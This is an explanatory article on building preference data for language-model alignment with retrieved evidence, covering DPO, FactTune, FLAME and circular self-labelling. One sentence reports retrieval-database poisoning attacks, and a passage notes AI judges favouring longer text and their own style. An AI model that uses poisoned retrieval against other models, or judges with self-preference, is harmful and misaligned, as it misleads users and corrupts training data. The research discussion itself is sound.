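# Using Retrieved Evidence to Produce Preference Data for AI Alignment, and the Risk of Amplifying the Generator's Own Biases

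## How preference data trains a model and where retrieval enters

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. After this stage it can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, answer plainly and refuse requests they consider harmful. Engineers often call this further training "alignment".

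Much of alignment training works by comparing responses. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. The prompt and its two marked responses are called a preference pair. Language models now commonly write both responses and pick the better one, sometimes with the same model doing both. This costs far less than paying people, but the same factual mistake or stylistic habit can affect both the responses and the choice between them.

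One way to bring in information from outside the model is retrieval, which searches an external collection of documents. Researchers have used retrieved documents to write the better response, to score candidate responses, to inform the judge, and to look up how people ruled on similar cases. It is less clear how much this reduces the effect of a model's own errors and biases on the data, and when the trained model ends up with more of them than the model that wrote the data.

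### One prompt, two responses

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which the prompt asks for a biography of Qomolangma, the Tibetan name for Mount Everest, within 100 words. Response A runs to 132 words and gives the height as 8,868.86 metres. Response B uses 96 words and gives the correct height, 8,848.86 metres. In this example, a conventional scoring model scores A higher for its style and length, even though A breaks the word limit and overstates the height by 20 metres.

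The generator writes the candidate responses. The judge, a person or a model, decides which is better or scores each one. The trained model is the one whose behaviour the preference pairs will change. One model can fill more than one of these roles; for example, the trained model may also be the generator.

Preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people judge the responses, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) gives the cost of human comparisons as the main reason developers turned to AI feedback, in some cases with a written list of principles to guide the AI judge. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the usual way to produce the data, in which two responses to each prompt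 are sampled from one model or several, the judge scores both, and the higher-scoring response is labeled preferred and the lower rejected.

Some developers label responses by which model wrote them instead of judging each pair. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took every preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The reasoning is that the contrast between the two responses teaches more than the choice of models that write them. Retrieval can replace the difference in model size, with the preferred response written from documents and the rejected one from memory.

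Preference training is only one part of the work that follows the first stage of training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. He says it mainly affects style and tastes that are hard to quantify. It will therefore handle facts, such as the height of a mountain, well only if the preference labels happen to track which answers are correct.

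### From verdicts to rewards

The standard mathematical link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt a number r(y), the reward, and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 0.3 means that the judge picks A about 57% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

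A reward model is a network that learns these scores from pairs of responses. Developers usually take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single score, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, whether or not the preferred response is true. If the judges in the training data liked longer and more polished answers, a successfully trained model should give response A a high score.

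Developers then train the language model to maximize its average reward from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, which is normally the language model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

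This problem has an exact solution. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and p(y) for the probability under the best possible trained model. Then

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one.

Dividing the reward gap by β can turn a slight preference in the judge into a strong one in the trained model. Suppose the reward gap between A and B is 0.3 in A's favour, which corresponds to a judge that picks A 57% of the time, and suppose β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, and if we ignore every other response, the trained model would write A about 95% of the time. With β at 1, it would write A 57% of the time, matching the judge.

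When the reference model also wrote the data, that rise from 50% to 95% is a case of amplification, meaning that a trait becomes more frequent or stronger in the trained model than in the model that produced its data. A mild, consistent preference and a small β are enough to produce this rise in the calculation. Real training runs usually stop well short of the exact solution, and real reward models are noisy, so the figure shows the direction of the effect and how strong it can be, but it is not a forecast.

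### Training directly on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can run backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and a separate reward model becomes unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and minimises, averaged over all pairs,

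loss = −log σ( β log(p(W)/q(W)) − β log(p(L)/q(L)) ),

where W is the preferred response, L is the rejected one, and p is now the model in training.

Suppose a style-driven judge labels A preferred and B rejected in the Qomolangma pair, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that partway through training, the log-ratio log(p/q) is +2 for A and −1 for B. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write A, and about 0.37 times as likely to write B. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when the model and its reference were identical. Training has reduced the loss while making the model much more likely to overstate the mountain's height by twenty metres.

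If the judge had chosen B, the same model would show a margin of −0.3 and a loss of about 0.85. The next update would also be larger, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. Lambert writes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. So even a correct label on a correct response does not guarantee that the model learns to write 8,848.86, and it may mainly learn to avoid the rejected response.

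A pair also records which response is better, but not by how much. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a judge scores two responses 9 and 8 out of 10. If that is the only pair, the best fit puts all the probability on the first response and none on the second, so the model unlearns a response that was nearly as good. A response that scored 1 is still preferred over one that scored 0, so DPO will reinforce it.

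The label covers the whole response. Response B is shorter than A, keeps to the limit and has the right height, and a preference for B does not show which of these differences led to it. Yang and colleagues cite later work by Rafailov and others in which weak or small models tended to learn simple features of preference data, such as length, instead of the qualities the judges cared about. Anyone who builds pairs to teach accuracy has to worry about what else differs between the two responses.

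Reinforcement learning with a reward model is still used, and Lambert reports that it tends to do slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons. DPO has stayed popular because it is simpler and takes less compute. It also lets researchers test a new way of building preference pairs without changing anything else.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means writing an answer with retrieved documents in the model's input. A typical system first splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query. The search component, called the retriever, compares the query with the passages and returns the few best matches. It compares them either by the words they share or by lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Software then adds the retrieved passages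 to the question and gives both to the language model, which writes the answer.

A retrieval-written answer is one the model writes with retrieved text in its input. A closed-book answer comes only from what the model absorbed in training. Asked for the height of Qomolangma without retrieved text, a model may hallucinate, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, and answer 8,868.86 metres. If its input includes an encyclopedia entry on the mountain, the same model can read the correct figure there.

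The model can still ignore that figure, and the passage may be wrong or about a different mountain. It may even have been written to mislead the model. Yang and colleagues describe experiments by Chen and others in which a very small number of poisoned entries in a retrieval database made attacks on a language model succeed at a high rate, with no change to the model itself.

In ordinary use, retrieval supplies documents when someone asks a question. When retrieval helps produce preference data, the documents influence the preference pairs before training, and the trained model may later face the same question without any documents. It retains only what it learned from the pairs, which could be a fact such as a mountain's height, a habit of checking, or just the style of text written with reference material at hand.

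### Where documents can enter the data

The generator can also use retrieval to write the preferred response. It answers the Qomolangma prompt twice, once without sources and once with an encyclopedia passage, and the developers label the second answer as preferred, so they don't need a judge. This method relies on the answer written with retrieval being better, which won't be true for some prompts. The preference data will also include every stylistic difference between the two kinds of answer, along with the difference in accuracy.

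Retrieval can also come after the responses are written, when they are scored. A checker breaks each response into separate claims, looks for passages that support or contradict each one, and scores the response on the results. Response A loses points for the wrong height and B does not, so B correctly ranks above A even though both were written from memory. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that uses external tools to assess long answers and uses the results to select training data. Language models trained on this data improved more than models trained on data filtered by existing reward models.

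A judge that compares whole responses can also receive documents or search for them. It uses this evidence to reach a general verdict, still weighing accuracy against style, completeness and obedience to the prompt. *ARM-Thinker* (2025) applies this to tasks that mix images and text, where the judge can call a retrieval tool to find the relevant pages of a long document before it scores an answer. Its average improvement on reward-modelling benchmarks was 16.2%, but the judge also had tools for inspecting images closely and checking instructions, so this figure does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Peng and colleagues add a factuality score to an ordinary preference reward.

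Finally, a system can retrieve past judgements or written rules. For the Qomolangma prompt, it might find a case in which people rejected a lively answer for exceeding its word limit, or a guideline that makes such limits binding. Either would favour B. Because this kind of retrieval supplies human standards rather than facts, as the other kinds do, it would help little if both responses were 96 words long and one gave the wrong height.

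### Circularity

A preference label is circular to the extent that it depends on the model that wrote the responses being compared, or on close relatives of that model. In the simplest case, a model writes responses A and B from memory, without retrieval, and then picks one. If it learned the wrong height for Qomolangma in training, say 8,868.86 metres, that error affects both what it writes and which response it picks. The model will tend to mark its own error as correct, and the DPO loss will then make the error more likely.

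A model added to verify the judge's rewards needs a verifier of its own. *DUAL RM*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues, calls this the "Matryoshka Doll Problem", after the nested Russian dolls, and says that in practice people have to keep supplying labels to end the series of verifiers. Retrieved documents look attractive because they might end it with text that no model in the series produced.

How far they do so depends on who wrote the responses, who judged them, who chose the search query and who selected the documents.

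If one model wrote both responses, both are limited by its blind spots. A search can show that response A gives the wrong height, but if both responses give the same wrong height, 8,868.86 metres, choosing between them cannot favour the correct figure. Including responses from several models, or one written from documents, widens the choice.

The query determines which documents can be retrieved. "Height of Qomolangma" doesn't assume an answer, but a query that the generator builds from its own claim, such as "Qomolangma 8,868.86 m", favours pages with that incorrect height, if any exist. A model can also fail to search for claims it treats as settled, so it may not check its confident errors, which most need a search.

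A search engine ranks the results by its own rules, which have little to do with the generator. If a language model then picks the passages it rates most relevant, its biases return at that step, and it may drop the one page that contradicts it. Some systems even let a model write the "evidence" from memory. Peng and colleagues' fact-checker can use either a search engine or what the language model already knows, and the second setting looks like a search but uses no outside source.

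Even with good documents, the judge can still choose the response they contradict. Lambert notes that frontier models such as GPT-4 are known to favour longer responses and text that resembles their own (self-preference), so the preferred responses in a dataset are somewhat more likely to come from the judge's family or from a model with a similar style. A judge with both biases could have the correct height of Qomolangma in its input, identify the error in response A, and still prefer A because it reads better.

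## Labelling a model's own answers by checking them against Wikipedia

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of labels produced with and without documents in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They built preference pairs from a model's own answers in two ways. One method checks the answers against Wikipedia, and the other uses only how consistently the model answers the same question when asked it repeatedly. The rest of the pipeline is the same, so the comparison nearly isolates the documents' effect on the labels.

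Tian and colleagues wanted to avoid the need for human labels. They cite estimates that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one biography, and that checking 505 costs about $2,000. They used Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by today's standards.

### From prompts to pairs

The prompts ask for short biographies of 355 well-known people or ask questions about 200 common medical conditions. Each person and condition has a Wikipedia article. The team trained on 296 of the people and 150 of the conditions and kept the rest for testing.

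The generator samples ten answers to each biography prompt and six to each medical question. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A scorer then gives each claim a number, and the average of these numbers is the answer's truthfulness score.

The pipeline compares every answer with every other answer to the same prompt. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred response, and the pipeline discards pairs with equal scores. Ten answers to a prompt make 45 pairs, so the 296 training biographies yield up to 13,320 pairs.

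Before DPO, the team fine-tunes the model to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad. The resulting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model is the starting point for DPO and the main baseline.

### Checking claims against an article

The Wikipedia version, FactTune-FS, uses FactScore, a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. For a single answer,

FactScore = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the answer).

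Each claim is checked separately, because about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. A retriever finds relevant passages in the Wikipedia article, and a language model checks whether they support the claim. In FactTune-FS, this checker is a Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for fact-checking. Although the evidence comes from outside, the model that evaluates it is closely related to the generator.

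"Supported" means that the chosen source backs the claim, which is not quite the same as the claim being true. The score weights every claim equally and doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer with only two safe claims can get a perfect 1.

Min and colleagues also measured how much the documents help a checker. People found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate for the same facts was 82.1% from memory and 47.6% with retrieved passages. But a small Llama model overestimated support even with passages, rating 75.4% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies as supported, compared with 58.3% for people.

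### Using the model's agreement with itself

FactTune-MC, the version without documents, uses the model's confidence instead. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question needs to be specific because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw some answers about basketball, making the model look unsure of a fact it reproduces reliably.

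Llama-1 then answers the question 20 times. Software groups the matching answers, and the share in the largest group is the claim's score. For example, if the largest group has 17 of the 20 answers, the score is 0.85. This works to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives more consistently are more often correct.

As the paper describes it, the score comes from the largest group of answers, whether or not that group includes the original claim. If a biography calls Ma a flutist and 19 of the 20 new answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. FactTune-MC thus measures how consistent the model's answers to a question are, without directly measuring whether they agree with the claim.

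### One biography scored both ways

Suppose that a model writes a short biography of Qomolangma with five claims. The scores below are invented.

| Claim | True? | FactTune-FS | FactTune-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies on the border of China and Nepal | Yes | 1 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| It is 8,868.86 metres high | No | 0 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Climbers first reached the summit in 1953 | Yes | 1 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
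| The first climbers left sweets on the summit | Yes | 0 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| It got its English name in 1841 | No | 0 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| **Average** | | **0.40** | **0.70** |

The true claim about sweets gets 0 from FactTune-FS because, in this example, the retriever misses the passage that mentions them.

A second answer is identical except that it gives the correct height, 8,848.86 metres. Its FactTune-FS score is 0.60, so it becomes the preferred response. Its FactTune-MC score is still 0.70, because the question about the height and the largest group of answers are unchanged, so the pipeline discards the pair as a tie. If the pipeline draws 20 fresh answers for each version, the label depends on chance.

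A third answer leaves out the false date for the English name and is otherwise the same as the first. Both methods score it higher than the first, by 0.50 to 0.40 and by 0.80 to 0.70. But both would also give a higher score to an answer that left out the true claim about the sweets instead.

### What the training changed

The baselines were the SFT model; Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences; and inference-time intervention (ITI) and DoLa, two methods that intervene in a model's internal computation while it generates text. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer, as counted by FactScore.

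| Method | Biographies, Llama-1 | Biographies, Llama-2 | Medical, Llama-1 | Medical, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 / 12.2 | 12.2 / 5.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| ITI | 11.7 / 6.7 | 18.5 / 5.8 | 8.9 / 5.2 | 11.0 / 4.1 |
| DoLa | 11.8 / 3.8 | 13.4 / 5.8 | 8.0 / 5.9 | 9.7 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | – | 19.0 / 6.4 | – | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| FactTune-FS | 14.8 / 3.8 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
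| FactTune-MC | 10.6 / 2.9 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Compared with SFT, FactTune-FS produced more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones in all four settings. FactTune-MC reduced errors in biographies by about as much, but its biographies also contained fewer correct facts. On medical questions with Llama-1, it produced more correct and more incorrect facts, and the share of correct facts rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

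FactTune-FS had an advantage in this test because FactScore both labelled its training data and graded its answers. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people to count the facts and errors in answers from the Llama-1 models, using the relevant Wikipedia article as a reference. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. This supports the gain, but only as measured against Wikipedia. The human check left out FactTune-MC, which matters less because FactTune-MC's labels never used Wikipedia, so FactScore was already an independent test.

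GPT-4 also rated the FactTune-FS answers as less conversational than the SFT answers for 31 of 40 Llama-1 questions and 21 of 32 Llama-2 questions. The labels were based only on factual claims, so this is a small example of style changing along with the trait the pairs were meant to teach.

The fine-tuned models still made many false claims. In sample biographies of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, FactTune-FS listed a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in, and FactTune-MC dated the film to 2012, five years too early.

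### Why a circular label helped

FactTune-MC ranks answers from a Llama model using repeated samples from a Llama model, so its labels are almost entirely circular. GPT-3.5 split the answers into claims and wrote questions about them, but did not judge whether the claims were true. Even so, errors in biographies fell by more than half.

The likely reason is that many hallucinations are guesses. A model that has no stable answer to "When was she born?" gives a different year each time, so the claim scores low. If a fact appeared often in its training text, the model repeats it in nearly every sample. Preference training then shifts probability towards the claims that the model repeats and away from those that change between samples. The model states fewer guesses as a result, though it learns no new facts.

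So a circular label can still be useful if the model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers do. More recent evidence also suggests this for simple questions. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six open models of up to 8 billion parameters to abstain, using the models' own token probabilities and no correctness labels. On short factual questions in English, the results were competitive with training on labelled data.

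### Errors that every sample repeats

The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as with the height in the example. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases by sampling 15 extra answers per question and selecting the errors that all 15 repeated. They then tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings and is closely related to FactTune-MC's score.

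They reported how often the measure ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For a Llama-3.1 model on science questions, this was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were all the same. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. So as models grow, a larger share of their errors are repeated ones, which a self-supplied label misses.

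Reasoning before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models while keeping their weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics benchmark, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on biographies is a guess. But agreement between samples seems to be weaker evidence of truth in a reasoning model than it was in Llama-1.

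Training can also reinforce a repeated error. An answer that states a confident falsehood will outscore one that states a truth the model reproduces only occasionally, and DPO will then push the model towards the falsehood. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with little labelled data, warns of the same problem with rewards based on confidence. A later section discusses whether the damage builds up when a model trains repeatedly on its own preferences.

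An article can expose an error that a model keeps repeating, if at least one sampled answer gets the fact right. A different model may also help. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating one.

### FactTune as a baseline

Later researchers have mostly used FactTune as a baseline to improve on. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, asked the model directly to estimate the probability that its own claim is true, instead of sampling repeatedly as FactTune-MC does. The model's estimates were overconfident, so they first trained it on true-or-false questions built from reference answers, which brought outside information back into a method that otherwise relied on the model itself. With this training, the method beat FactTune-MC on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a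 set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Another criticism is that a preferred biography usually contains some false sentences, which DPO reinforces along with the rest. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the training skip false sentences in preferred answers and true sentences in rejected ones. On biographies by a Llama-3.1 model, FactTune raised the share of correct facts from 30.3% to 38.0%, and Mask-DPO raised it to 39.4%. Mask-DPO's answers had fewer correct facts than FactTune's, 12.2 against 15.9 per answer, but the share was higher because incorrect facts fell even more. The choice of checker also mattered. On a second set of questions, ordinary DPO did better with labels from Mask-DPO's checker than FactTune did with labels from FactScore, even when FactScore graded the test.

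The gains also seem mostly limited to topics close to those used in training. *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two Chinese models with FactTune-FS and tested them on short factual questions. One stayed at 56% and the other rose from 48% to 50%, while both scored lower on a test of general ability. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) likewise found factuality preference training ineffective on questions outside the training domain. FactTune's pairs may teach a model to write careful biographies more than to be accurate in general.

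In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) combined retrieved evidence with the model's own confidence, two signals that FactTune had used separately. Their model lists its claims and states its confidence in each. A second model then corrects the confidence levels that conflict with the retrieved evidence, but leaves the claims unchanged. The corrected list becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one, so the two responses differ only in confidence and the reasoning behind it. Together with a later stage that rewards correct claims, this raised accuracy on biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. Liu and Wang trained confidence and accuracy separately because a single reward for both pushed the model to state high confidence in everything.

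*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful with all such numbers. The researchers reproduced five of FactTune's successors, though not FactTune itself, and applied them to one Llama-3.1 model. None made the model substantially more factual than it was before this training, although the training runs were smaller than the originals.

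They also found that the choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method did. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A checker that treats missing support as an error, as FactScore does, would mark the rest as errors, and a model trained on those labels would learn to leave out true details that one article doesn't mention.

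## Using retrieval-written answers as the preferred side

FactTune used documents only to choose between answers the model had written from memory. An obvious next step is to have the model write the preferred answer from documents and to reject the one it wrote from memory. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME*, and the trained model made many more factual errors than before.

### The biography experiment

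Lin and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. It had no instruction training, so they put a few example biographies in its prompt. For each of 495 people, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its input. They tested on biographies of 183 other people and graded the answers with FactScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

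They then trained the model in four ways. Two used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on the closed-book biographies and the other on the retrieval-written ones. The other two used DPO. In one, they followed FactTune and used FactScore to rank the closed-book biographies against each other. In the other, they labelled the retrieval-written biographies as preferred and the closed-book ones as rejected, without checking individual pairs. The training prompts were requests for a biography, with no passages included.

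| Model | FactScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on closed-book answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-written answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, closed-book answers ranked by FactScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-written preferred to closed-book | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

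The retrieval-written answers were much more accurate than the closed-book ones, but the model scored 2.2 points lower after fine-tuning on them than after fine-tuning on its own answers. That small gap could be chance. With DPO, FactScore was 12.2 points lower than after fine-tuning on retrieval-written answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Most of that fall came from new errors. Correct facts dropped by less than one per biography, while incorrect facts rose by about eleven. The model was making roughly ten more claims per biography, and the training answers don't seem to explain this. For the people in the test set, the untrained model made about 35 claims with passages and 36 without, while the DPO model made about 48. DPO rewards the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can push a model well past both.

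The two DPO runs differ in more than the use of documents. The run that followed FactTune had the same advantage as FactTune-FS, because FactScore both ranked its training answers and graded the test. In the other run, some preferred answers were probably less accurate than the rejected ones, and the two kinds of answer may also have differed in style. A third run that preferred retrieval-written answers only when FactScore also ranked them higher would have helped separate these effects, but Lin and colleagues didn't report one.

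### Facts the model does not hold

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that retrieval-written answers contain information the model doesn't have. Suppose a passage says an obscure composer was born in Graz in 1871, and the model copies this into the preferred answer. The training prompt doesn't include the passage, so DPO makes "Graz" and "1871" more likely after a prompt that contains only the composer's name.

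The model can achieve this by memorising the two facts, which won't help with anyone else. It can also learn a habit of giving a specific town and year for any obscure composer, so it will guess when it doesn't know a composer's birthplace. If the rejected answer was vaguer, DPO also teaches the model to avoid vagueness.

The generator uses the retrieved documents to write the preferred answer W, so it draws W from p(W | question, documents). But training raises p(W | question), and the model has to answer without the documents.

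Other experiments support parts of this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples in their training data. The paper's remedy is to add a few examples of known facts late in training.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly. They split human-written answers into claims and estimated which ones a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already knew. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen3 answered each twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. They then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3 on the same prompts, varying the share of known claims in the training answers.

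| Known claims in training answers | Supported share of claims in biographies | Refusals out of 500 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 38.7 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 38.4 |

Much of the jump to 69.9 comes from refusals, which their version of FactScore counts as perfectly accurate. The biographies that the first model did write were still more accurate than those of the other two, but it produced the fewest supported claims in total. Training on answers in which half the claims were unknown did about as much harm as training on answers in which all of them were unknown, so a developer can't assume that a mostly familiar answer is safe. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and the effect may differ with DPO.

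Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

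Kaplan and colleagues argue that if the cause were a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, any unknown facts should do similar damage. To test this, they invented entities, giving some realistic names and others random identifiers. New facts about entities with realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, while facts about those with random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million of them. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

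Both explanations may be right, because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model previously answered correctly, while a biography can also contain claims about things the model never learned. In the FLAME experiment, the number of correct facts hardly changed while the number of errors rose by almost half, which looks more like extra guessing than lost knowledge.

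### What carries over without the documents

Training on answers written from documents can teach a model facts if the later questions concern the same documents. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, trained a Llama-3.1 model on answers about one research paper at a time, then asked it about that paper without supplying the text. Its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.148 to 0.485 when it was trained only to imitate answers written with access to the paper. The untrained model scored 0.764 when given the paper in its input. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reports that a similar method can match RAG on one reading-comprehension benchmark. In FLAME's experiment, none of the people in the test questions appeared in the training data, so memorised facts could not help much.

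Skills seem to carry over more easily than facts, because a hint about how to shop applies to later purchases, while knowing one composer's birthplace doesn't help a model work out another's. In *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) collected hints from an AI agent's failures and retrieved them to guide better attempts at similar tasks. They then trained a model on those attempts with the hints removed. Without retrieval, the trained model scored 72 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 61 for the baselines.

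This may also explain an apparent conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which found that DPO's results depend most on the quality of the preferred responses. FLAME's retrieval-written answers were 16 points more accurate than the closed-book ones but made the model worse. An accurate answer can be a poor training example if the model doesn't know the facts in it.

### FLAME's remedy

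Lin and colleagues concluded that the model should write its own factual training answers and that documents should only help rank them. They built this into a general pipeline for a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and compared it with a standard pipeline.

The standard pipeline first fine-tunes the model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, plus some examples of how to grade responses. The model then writes four answers to each of 20,000 more instructions and scores them from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the instruction. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, so the labels depend entirely on the model's scoring of its own answers.

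FLAME changes this pipeline in three steps:

1. The standard fine-tuned model sorts the instructions by whether answering them needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It put 1,013 of the 3,200 in this group. "Give me a brief history of coffee" belongs there, while a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't.
2. For the fact-seeking instructions, answers by the model before any fine-tuning replace the human ones. Its prompt includes five similar instructions with human answers, to show the expected form. The other instructions keep their human answers.
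3. For DPO, the pipeline adds a second set of pairs for fact-seeking instructions. It scores the model's own answers much as FactTune-FS does, with ten retrieved passages as evidence, but pairs only the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The pipeline discards a pair if the two answers differ by more than 0.5 in their scores for following the instruction.

The last rule limits how much the factuality pairs can reduce helpfulness. The fact-checker is only roughly accurate. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the rank correlation with human annotations was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

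The table compares the stages on biographies and on Alpaca Fact, a set of fact-seeking questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's AlpacaEval answers to those of the standard pipeline, so 50% means a tie.

| Training | Biographies, FactScore | Correct / incorrect facts | Alpaca Fact, FactScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 27.1% |
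| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 50.0% |
| FLAME's SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 50.4% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 51.2% |

FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points above the standard pipeline's 42.3. Its win rate against that pipeline was 51.2%, so the two models were about equally helpful. Most of the gain on biographies came from changing the fine-tuning answers, and the retrieval-checked pairs added only 1.6 points. On Alpaca Fact, those pairs added 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained.

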